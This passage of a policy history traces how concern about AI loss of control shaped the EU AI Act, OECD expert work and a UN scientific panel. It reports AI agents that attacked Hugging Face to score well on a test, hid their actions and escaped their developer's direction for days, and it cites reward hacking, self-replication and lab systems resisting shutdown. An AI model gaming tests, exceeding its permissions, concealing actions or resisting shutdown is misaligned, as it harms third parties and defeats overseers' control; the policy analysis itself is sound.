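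Companies had far better private access to officials than civil society or academics did. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of an AI safety think tank, repeats Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In December, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) complained that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to see commissioners and heads of state. Binding rules on models still survived in a narrower form, which suggests that access did not decide the outcome. The meeting count is a rough guide, though, because it puts Altman, who had publicly asked for regulation, in the same industry category as Mistral, which had not.

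Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

### What became law

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open models are exempt from some of these duties. Further duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread widely through products that use them.

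The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. Sanders and Casar later chose the same figure for their proposed pause. A provider must notify the Commission when a model crosses this threshold, but may argue that the model is harmless despite crossing it. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), providers in the category must evaluate and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents and how they responded. The Act also requires them to test how a model responds to deliberate attack and to protect it from theft.

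*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) objects that the threshold, when adopted, covered only the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and left people free to misuse smaller ones. No Mistral model exceeded the threshold in December 2023, which probably made the deal easier for France to accept. Training runs have grown so much since then that the threshold now covers dozens of models.

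The AI Act mentions loss of control in recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the purpose of the articles. The recital lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed five weeks before the deal on the Act. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

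The same recital also covers disinformation, discrimination and attacks on infrastructure. The Act does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties. According to another recital, the duties on general-purpose models do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion could matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside a company before any release.

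### The people who wrote the code

The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four groups, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part.

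Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Bareis and colleagues count his appointment among the signs that concern about existential risk was entering policy. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who had helped lead the writing of the International AI Safety Report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British government before Bletchley. Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright. Marietje Schaake, who eight years earlier had tried to delete the sentence about the survival of the species, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, lead author on the paper about frontier AI regulation that British researchers had taken to Downing Street in 2023.

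The finished code, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control takes up part of one recital in the Act. The code gives it a heading of its own, defines it in close to the usual way, and lists self-replication, deception, resistance to changed goals and self-improvement as possible sources. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test for each danger and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

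Some of the Act's negotiators objected to this direction. In March 2025, Benifei (2025) and others, including a representative of the Spanish presidency, complained about a late draft to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They argued that the drafters had confused the capabilities that put a model in the category with the risks such models pose to society, and had neglected fundamental rights and democracy. The final code also directs companies to consider rights and democracy, but the four risks are the only ones that every company must assess. The dispute suggests that the experts gave loss of control more weight than some legislators had intended.

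Industry also lobbied over the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. Most leading developers eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

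### ChatGPT or the scientists?

The release of ChatGPT is probably the better explanation for why the Act regulates general-purpose models as firmly as it does. Before the release, the Council had postponed the difficult decisions, and the members of the Parliament gave the spread of such systems as their reason for reconsidering. Firm regulation did not depend on concern about superintelligence, since Gebru and her colleagues had separate reasons for wanting the models covered, as did small companies that would otherwise carry the legal burden.

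The scientists' influence is clearer in the rules on control. A legislator alarmed by a chatbot that invents facts has no obvious reason to worry about models that copy themselves. That idea came from safety researchers, by way of Bletchley and then the code. Their letters of November 2023 may also have helped to save the binding rules, but the Parliament was already determined to keep them, and nobody has shown that a letter changed the position of France, Germany or Italy. The warning had reached the top of the Commission by that September, when von der Leyen referred to extinction, but her reference does not show that the Commission negotiated differently afterwards.

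Timing mattered more than public use of ChatGPT or scientists' warnings. Americans used ChatGPT too, and Congress heard many of the same scientists in person, but it had no bill on its way to a vote. In Brussels, negotiators had to decide how to handle general-purpose AI because both chambers had already included it in their texts. Kingdon's account fits well here, except that the policy window was open before most of the famous warnings arrived. Haas's theory fits the code better, because members of an expert community wrote it themselves rather than advising its drafters.

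### Enforcement, and superintelligence in the Parliament

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information and test models itself. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, the office can also require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In 2023, Russell had asked the US Senate for compulsory recalls. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

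In spring 2026, the Commission was still consulting on draft rules for testing models and penalising companies. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the initiative on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He had been the contact for the institute's first paper on general-purpose AI four years earlier.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the think tank's head considers it entirely plausible that the Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even when companies plainly break it. He compares it with the EU's social media law, which he thinks the Commission has barely enforced. That is a little harsh, since the Commission fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025. He also has an interest in the answer, because his organisation exists to persuade officials and works with the AI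 Office on tests for manipulation. But he is right that a regulator needs political support to recall a product from one of the world's richest companies.

Superintelligence came up again at the Parliament in February 2026, when Stuart Russell and the campaign group PauseAI met members in Brussels. PauseAI's own account, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes four of them. Benifei called loss of control a real threat. Ondřej Kolář thanked PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, for "sharing the worries I have", and Saskia Bricmont said that momentum was building towards a moratorium. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach.

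Russell told them that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That is higher than the median answer in the 2022 survey that peers had cited in the House of Lords, though the survey asked about advanced AI in general. The meeting was not a debate or a formal hearing, and four sympathetic members out of 720 are weak evidence of the Parliament's opinion. On the scale of uptake, the meeting was little more than a mention, though the Parliament had already helped to pass a binding rule.

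Fournes told the members that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. He wanted them to support a pause, and argued that Europe had leverage over other countries because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use optics made by Zeiss in Germany.

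## The OECD and its expert groups

The Paris-based Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. The United States, Britain and Japan are members, but China is not. The OECD influences governments mainly through definitions, statistics and standards that they copy into their own policies. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot fine an AI company or recall a model. In October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, OECD staff discussed existential risk from AI in private with 11 outside experts. Over the next two years, larger groups and then government officials considered the idea, and the wording became milder.

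### Who decides at the OECD

The Council makes the OECD's formal decisions, and every member country has a seat on it. The founding convention requires mutual agreement, so a single government can block a text, or abstain and let the others proceed without it. Committees of national officials prepare the Council's work, and each has working parties for particular subjects. A secretariat of permanent staff does the research and writes the drafts. Outside experts advise on AI "in an informal capacity", according to a 2023 OECD concept note, and have no vote.

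An expert can therefore get an idea into the organisation by convincing a few staff members, who choose the guests and write up the discussion. But turning the idea into OECD policy requires the consent of governments with very different interests in AI. The usual result is a Recommendation, which has no legal force. According to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation is a political commitment that the OECD expects governments to do their best to follow.

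### The AI Principles of 2019

That Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, which had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and technical bodies. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Officials then turned its conclusions into a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

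Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust and safe, and the people who build and run it should be accountable for it. None of the principles mentions superintelligence or extinction. The preamble comes closest to discussing long-term risk when it remarks that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". The idea was already available, since the Asilomar principles had called for strict controls on self-improving systems two years earlier. But the committee had asked for principles that would encourage trust in AI and its adoption, and a warning about extinction would have served neither purpose.

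The Council has since revised the text twice, and both revisions moved it slightly closer to the concern about advanced AI. The 2019 definition of an AI system referred to human-defined objectives. In November 2023 the Council changed the wording to "explicit or implicit objectives", so the definition now covers a system that pursues a goal nobody wrote down. Stuart Russell's argument about loss of control begins with that possibility, and Russell helped to write the OECD's public explanation of the change. The OECD also had more ordinary reasons for the new definition, such as making clear that it covered chatbots and other generative AI. The EU put a nearly identical definition into the AI Act.

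In May 2024 ministers added that if AI systems risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour", people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission them. Russell had asked the US Senate for a kill switch ten months earlier. The OECD's version is much milder. It applies only "as appropriate" and covers a faulty benefits system as well as a rogue AI, so a government could accept it without believing that a machine would ever resist being switched off.

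### A closed workshop before ChatGPT

The private discussion in 2022 was part of a project called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. The OECD's AI unit organised it with the Strategic Foresight Unit, a team in the Secretary-General's office that helps governments think about possible futures. The OECD's summary of the meeting, held on 20 October, lists 11 guests. Four worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind. Five came from organisations concerned with extreme risks. They included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which briefed Downing Street the following year. The other two were Conrad Tucker, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Helen Toner of a Washington think tank.

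The experts agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention. They wanted governments to act early because they expected many of the risks to grow steadily as AI became more capable and more widely used. They also pointed to small versions of the problem in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to do better on a test did the same thing on a much larger scale.

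The guests expected an important milestone when developers combined language models with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties, and let the resulting system act directly on the internet for its users. Many AI agents now work this way. The guests conceded that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". They suggested that the OECD become a neutral authority on current and future levels of AI risk, and asked governments to monitor AI's progress.

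Their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field, since they focused on long-term risks and the OECD promised to consult more widely later. It is much better evidence of how the idea reached an institution. Neither the release of ChatGPT nor the open letters of 2023 can explain the workshop. Experts with known views had private access to the staff who would draft the OECD's work on AI, which is roughly what Haas's theory requires. It is less clear who had persuaded those staff to start a project on existential risks.

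### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The wider consultation began with a public forum on 19 April 2023, where the OECD announced three co-chairs for a new Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD balanced Russell, who had signed the pause letter three weeks earlier, with co-chairs from industry and government. Francesca Rossi led IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein was an official in the German labour ministry who later moved to the Chancellery.

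According to the OECD's summary of his speech, Russell predicted that general-purpose AI could raise world output tenfold, a gain he valued at $13.5 quadrillion. He doubted that larger language models alone would achieve general-purpose AI. To keep such machines safe, he wanted designers to make them serve people's interests while remaining uncertain about what those interests are, which would give the machines a reason to defer to people and let them switch the machines off. He also wanted governments to reverse their usual rule and allow an AI system only once it had been proved safe, treating advanced AI more like aircraft or nuclear power.

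Speakers from business wanted much lighter regulation. Sasha Rubel of Amazon's cloud division and Laurent Daudet of the French AI company LightOn preferred rules for particular high-risk uses, and Keith Strier of Nvidia warned against over-regulation.

The group's concept note nonetheless directly addresses the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as the stage at which AI could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities. Views differed on how likely AGI was and when it might arrive, but the note reports a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for AGI and reduce its risks well before anyone builds it. With this note the OECD reached the third stage of uptake, because it had created a standing group whose remit covered the concern.

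The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries when it first met on 13 July. The OECD's list of participants includes seven of the 11 guests from the 2022 workshop, along with Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. But they now worked alongside people with other priorities, such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, and Laurens van der Maaten of Meta.

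Hamish Hobbs, one of the seven, had attended the workshop for Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on extreme risks. By the following spring he was also advising the OECD's foresight unit, which brought him closer to the drafting, and in September he presented the unit's sketches of good and bad futures to the group. Haas had described this kind of move as the route to lasting influence.

Members agreed at the first meeting that they should respect their differences and not force a consensus. They were already divided on AGI, on existential risk, and on how much time to spend on either. Some thought governments tended to regulate too early on the basis of hypothetical harms. Another member hoped to narrow the disagreement over how likely existential risks were, which they thought would make effective policy easier to achieve.

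### How members ranked their ideas

The secretariat collected proposals from its own research, earlier events and the members, then asked the members to check the list. The resulting survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for "actionability", meaning how much difference a group of like-minded governments could make. The OECD also measured how much members disagreed about each item.

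The importance scale combined the size of an effect with its probability, so a member who thought extinction very unlikely could score it low however terrible it would be. Bareis and colleagues identified this difficulty in the usual formula for risk. The foresight unit sketched its desirable and undesirable futures using items from the top fifth for importance that were also in the top half for actionability, so a danger that members considered grave but thought governments could do little about would have been left out.

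The undesirable futures include poor governance of high-risk models, a shortage of technical tools for making AI safe, a race to the bottom between countries, misuse by malicious people, and harmful concentrations of power. None of them involves machines escaping human control. Loss of control may have scored too low on importance at the start, or later been judged not actionable enough. The staff may instead have thought that the items on governance and technical tools covered it.

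The secretariat had sorted the items into four groups by score, and it later reworded three of the labels. "Low-hanging fruit" became "policy opportunities", "dedicated attention needed" became "heightened attention needed", and "not worth it" became "not high priority". Members had also asked the secretariat to explain that a low score for actionability did not make a subject unimportant.

Some members doubted the scores, suspecting that AI safety had done well partly because it was familiar and that people find it hard to imagine futures beyond the concepts they already know. Members also argued over comparisons with nuclear weapons. One said the analogy failed because the harm from AI is invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. They seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would be harmful but that more controlled releases might help.

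By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 125 items, with five fewer risks, and the group had grown to about 65 members. According to the OECD's summary of that month's meeting, members would send comments on the draft paper, the secretariat would work them in, and government officials on the Working Party on AI Governance would review the text before publication.

At the same meeting, several members asked for a dedicated project on AGI and wanted to know what governments should do if it arrived by 2027. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one said that large technology companies often promoted it to help secure funding. Some questioned whether the concept was coherent. The concept note's claim of "broad consensus" therefore seems overstated, at least within this group.

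### Ten benefits, ten risks and ten actions

The group's main product, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out on 14 November. A shorter account on the OECD website, *AI's potential futures*, gives the report's three lists of ten items. The lists are independent, so items in the same row are not connected.

| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
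|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrictions or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races between companies and countries | Disclosure by developers |
| Progress on global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
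| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Cooperation to reduce racing |
| Better information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better health care and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of the workforce |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Limits on concentrated power |
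| Accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at particular benefits |

Of the ten risks, misaligned objectives is the closest to loss of control, which is not on the list. DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy* describes it more fully as unexpected harms from AI that does not match people's preferences. The OECD's website gives the example of hiring software that learns from past decisions and repeats their discrimination. It adds that misalignment could do more harm as AI becomes more autonomous, "including possible catastrophic consequences". People worried about biased hiring and people worried about extinction can both recognise their concern in this item.

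The same account mentions AGI by name only among the benefits, not the risks. Its entry on economic growth cites a speculative tenfold rise in world output, the same multiple that Russell had used at the forum.

Several of the policy actions would still help reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Safety research includes work on aligning AI with human values, and cooperation between governments could ease the pressure to release systems too early. But none of the actions goes as far as Russell's proposal that governments allow only systems proven safe.

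The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in its main report on the digital economy, presents the disagreement more openly. It mentions some experts' argument that humans could lose control of AGI, and immediately adds that others dispute whether AGI is plausible and think the subject distracts from nearer risks. This is a fair summary of the debate, but it gives officials no guidance on how to proceed.

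The group met again on the day the paper came out. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* reports that some participants feared losing control of advanced AI but that most hesitated to make it a near-term priority. Daniel Faggella, who heads the research company Emerj, belongs to the group, so this is one participant's impression, not the result of a vote.

Bengio presented a draft of the International AI Safety Report at that meeting. Members also discussed a survey on risk thresholds, the levels of danger or capability at which special rules apply. The OECD had received answers from 166 experts in its network and 45 contributors to a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but disagreed about what should happen when a system crosses one.

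The three proposals for 2025 covered AI agents, "red lines" in high-risk industries, and safety by design. In June the co-chairs and the secretariat had suggested a study to explain to policymakers the different sides of the debate on loss of control. That study was not among the three, although a project on AI agents could easily touch on the subject.

### The G7's reporting framework

The OECD also helps to monitor promises that other governments have negotiated. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should look for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recital 110 of the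 EU's AI Act describes self-copying models in almost the same words, so EU negotiators probably took that wording from the G7 code.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. The framework, now in its second version, is a questionnaire about how an organisation identifies risks, tests and protects its models, handles incidents and oversees this work internally. The OECD publishes the answers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to submit them. In September 2025 the OECD published a paper on the responses.

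Public answers make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one of them drops a precaution. But participation is voluntary, the OECD does not audit the answers, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice is more demanding because signatories must examine loss of control specifically, whereas a company can fill in the G7 questionnaire and say very little about that risk.

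### What agreement does to a warning

The search for agreement at the OECD gave the concern official standing but removed most of its urgency. A civil servant who would hesitate to cite a campaign group can cite an OECD paper that refers to catastrophic consequences, and the G20 and the EU have both adopted OECD language on AI. But the guests in 2022 had wanted governments to deal with the risks before they escalated, and two years later the nearest equivalent to that request was half a sentence in an entry about hiring software.

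The formal consensus rule cannot fully explain the change, because it applies to the Council and the group's members had rejected forced agreement. Much of the change happened before governments reviewed the paper. The secretariat had brought in people with other priorities, asked them to score more than a hundred items, and favoured the items that governments could act on. But the need for agreement did influence what the OECD would publish formally. In June 2024 the co-chairs and the secretariat proposed reserving formal publications for subjects on which experts thought alike and member governments fully agreed. Exploratory material would go into blog posts or working papers, which carry less weight.

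The milder wording may also be more accurate. If most informed people regard loss of control as one serious danger among several, the 2024 paper represents their view better than a workshop of specialists in extreme risk did. But an agreed statement hides how much people disagree. If half of a group puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five and the other half puts it near zero, all of them could sign a statement that catastrophe is possible. A minister who read it would not know that half of the experts were alarmed.

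At the November 2024 meeting, one expert suggested publishing the distribution of members' opinions instead of a consensus. The OECD was well placed to do this because it had measured disagreement since its first survey. Publishing the distribution would show readers both the alarm and the doubt, but it would also let each government pick an expert opinion that suited its existing policy. Governments that disagree about AGI can more easily work together on how to handle uncertainty, and in December 2026 the OECD published an article on managing AI risk under uncertainty.

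The OECD could in principle go further than this. Its members can negotiate binding treaties, as they did in 1997 with a convention against bribing foreign officials, and in September 2026 Darren Jones sent its head, among others, his letter calling for an AI treaty. But China is not a member and would have to join a treaty from outside, and the United States, whose president had just refused to slow AI development, has a seat on the OECD's Council.

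## The United Nations

The United Nations has 193 member states, including China and the many poor countries that belong to neither the OECD nor the G7. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. Concern about advanced AI reached the Council in July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. By December 2026 the UN had a permanent scientific panel that studies loss of control, but it had made no rules on the subject.

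### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain held the Council's rotating presidency in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting on 18 July. The presiding country proposes the subject of such meetings and usually finds the experts. Britain, which was preparing for the Bletchley summit, invited two experts to the Council meeting: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

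António Guterres, the Secretary-General, spoke before them. Most of his speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), concerned terrorism, false information, autonomous weapons, bias and how AI could help poor countries. He also told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". As in June, he relied on the experts' authority and did not make the argument himself. He took the UN Charter's reference to protecting succeeding generations as a mandate to deal with long-term global risks such as AI.

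He also welcomed proposals for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for aircraft; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research. A government could support a body like the climate panel without admitting inspectors, and the body the UN eventually created is closest to that model.

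According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark, the company executive, compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He asked governments to learn how to test AI systems so that they would not depend on companies for information. Clark did not mention extinction, but Yi Zeng told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, even though he thought existing AI had no real understanding and was not truly intelligent. He argued that people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses and had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

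A few governments took up the point. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Ecuador's ambassador asked how people could ensure that AI would serve them and not destroy them. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, wanted humanity to be able to press a pause button at critical moments. The American representative talked about false information, cyberattacks, human rights and military uses, but did not mention existential risk.

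Others doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. Brazil's ambassador argued that the General Assembly should lead it, because most of AI's effects would come from peaceful uses. Ghana's representative also wanted the wider UN membership to take part.

Countries that later held the presidency chose different experts. The United States invited Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li in December 2024, a few months after both opposed California's SB 1047. South Korea invited Yoshua Bengio in September 2025. The country holding the presidency therefore had considerable influence over what the Council heard about the danger, and an expert's appearance there is poor evidence of what its members believe.

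### Why development came first

Guterres had announced an advisory body on AI in his July speech, and that October he appointed 39 people to it. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, the Spanish official then leading the member states' negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024.

The members listed the risks of advanced AI among many others. They sorted the dangers by who would suffer, which drew attention to people with little protection against harms that already existed. They also counted a country's failure to benefit from AI as a danger. They considered an international agency with powers to verify compliance and enforce rules, but decided not to recommend one yet, though they thought it might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Instead they proposed a scientific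 panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund and a training network.

One of their findings helps to explain these priorities. They looked at seven prominent AI agreements and initiatives from outside the UN, and found that seven countries had joined all of them while 118 had joined none. Most of the 118 were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Governments that have had no part in such agreements have good reason to ask to be included before they discuss superintelligence.

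Poorer states also had more practical reasons. A country without large data centres has no frontier model to lose control of, but it would suffer if an American or Chinese company lost control of one. It can do very little about that danger, whereas a training programme or a shared computing centre would help it immediately. At the 2023 meeting, Mozambique's minister complained that computing power, electricity and skills were unevenly distributed. The representative of the United Arab Emirates, though from a rich state, worried that rigid rules would hold back emerging countries. Poorer states form a large majority in the General Assembly, so a text that offers them nothing will struggle to pass.

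In 2024 the General Assembly adopted AI resolutions proposed by the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries. The American resolution, adopted in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Both passed without a vote, and neither was about the risk of human extinction.

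The emphasis on development may even have helped the people who worried about loss of control. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding promises on technology, and agreed in it to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. In a speech that the United Nations published in July 2026, Guterres traced both to the advisory body and the compact. Many governments wanted the panel because it would give them expertise they could not afford at home. A proposal for a body to study extinction would probably have won far less support.

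### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

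The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and write a report every year, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Their work may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside their remit. UN staff provide support, but no government or UN official has to approve the findings. On the scale of uptake, the Panel is an expert body because its work covers loss of control and it has a permanent secretariat.

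Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley, so one scientist now leads the two main international reviews of AI. Ressa is best known for her work on how social media spreads lies, a harm that exists already, but she too had asked governments for an international agreement on AI in September 2025, before her appointment. The Assembly had chosen 40 experts from every region, but a sceptic could fairly point out that both chairs had already taken a side.

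The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may find it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

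The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports findings that there is no scientific guarantee AI will remain under human control and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because scientists can rarely guarantee that a new technology is free of a particular danger. The second is more informative, though it comes from laboratory tests, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had criticised earlier studies of that kind for attributing human motives to machines. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a summary from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, quotes a warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

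"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch (UN News, 2026). Less than a week later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the other body that the compact had promised. There he named killer robots as his chief concern, while other UN leaders talked about the few companies that shape the technology and about people's emotional attachment to AI (The Stack, 2026). He put safety first among his priorities in Geneva, but in another speech that month he put help for developing countries first and safety standards second (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

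### The brief on loss of control

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident three weeks after the preliminary report. The Panel's members made the incident the subject of their first brief and released an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

The Panel uses the usual definition of loss of control, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct or stop a system that acts on its own. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 sets a higher bar, which the incident involving OpenAI's agents did not meet because the company was able to contain them. The incident may have met the Panel's definition, since the agents had escaped OpenAI's direction for days. The danger can therefore appear to have moved closer between the two documents partly because the definition has changed.

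The members do not claim that people lost control in that sense. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to such a loss of control: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

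The members offer two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic computer security and should catch up. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, better security may not be enough, because future agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The phrase "goals of their own" is open to dispute, however. The agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set, so they may have pursued its goal by means it had forbidden. That would still be dangerous, but it is different from having independent goals.

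The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. The press release is less restrained in places. Its statement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" would, if read alone, alarm a minister more than the brief's conclusion warrants.

Qinghua Lu, a member who specialises in AI engineering, looked for remedies in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where organisations report incidents, submit to independent scrutiny and use several layers of protection. She thought these practices were a good start but might not be enough for more capable agents. The members also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. This is a bold suggestion at the UN, where collective security is the Security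 Council's responsibility.

### One week in New York

Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the day the brief came out. Hindustan Times (2026) lists 22 political leaders who back it, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Turkey, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

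They made three requests:

- AI companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks;
- governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise;
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross defined thresholds of capability.

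The third request is the most ambitious, because verification would mean checking what companies and countries actually do. But the leaders asked states only to "explore" it and did not specify the thresholds. The second request includes something for poorer countries, which may be why the list extends well beyond Europe.

In explaining their call, the leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained access to real systems without permission, and they cited warnings from scientists and technology executives. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that the first request came nine days after Dario Amodei offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. The request closely resembles the offer, though campaigners and the EU had wanted independent evaluation for years. CNA also reports the familiar suspicion about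 the companies' motives, along with the suggestion that they may have wanted an excuse to cut spending before selling shares.

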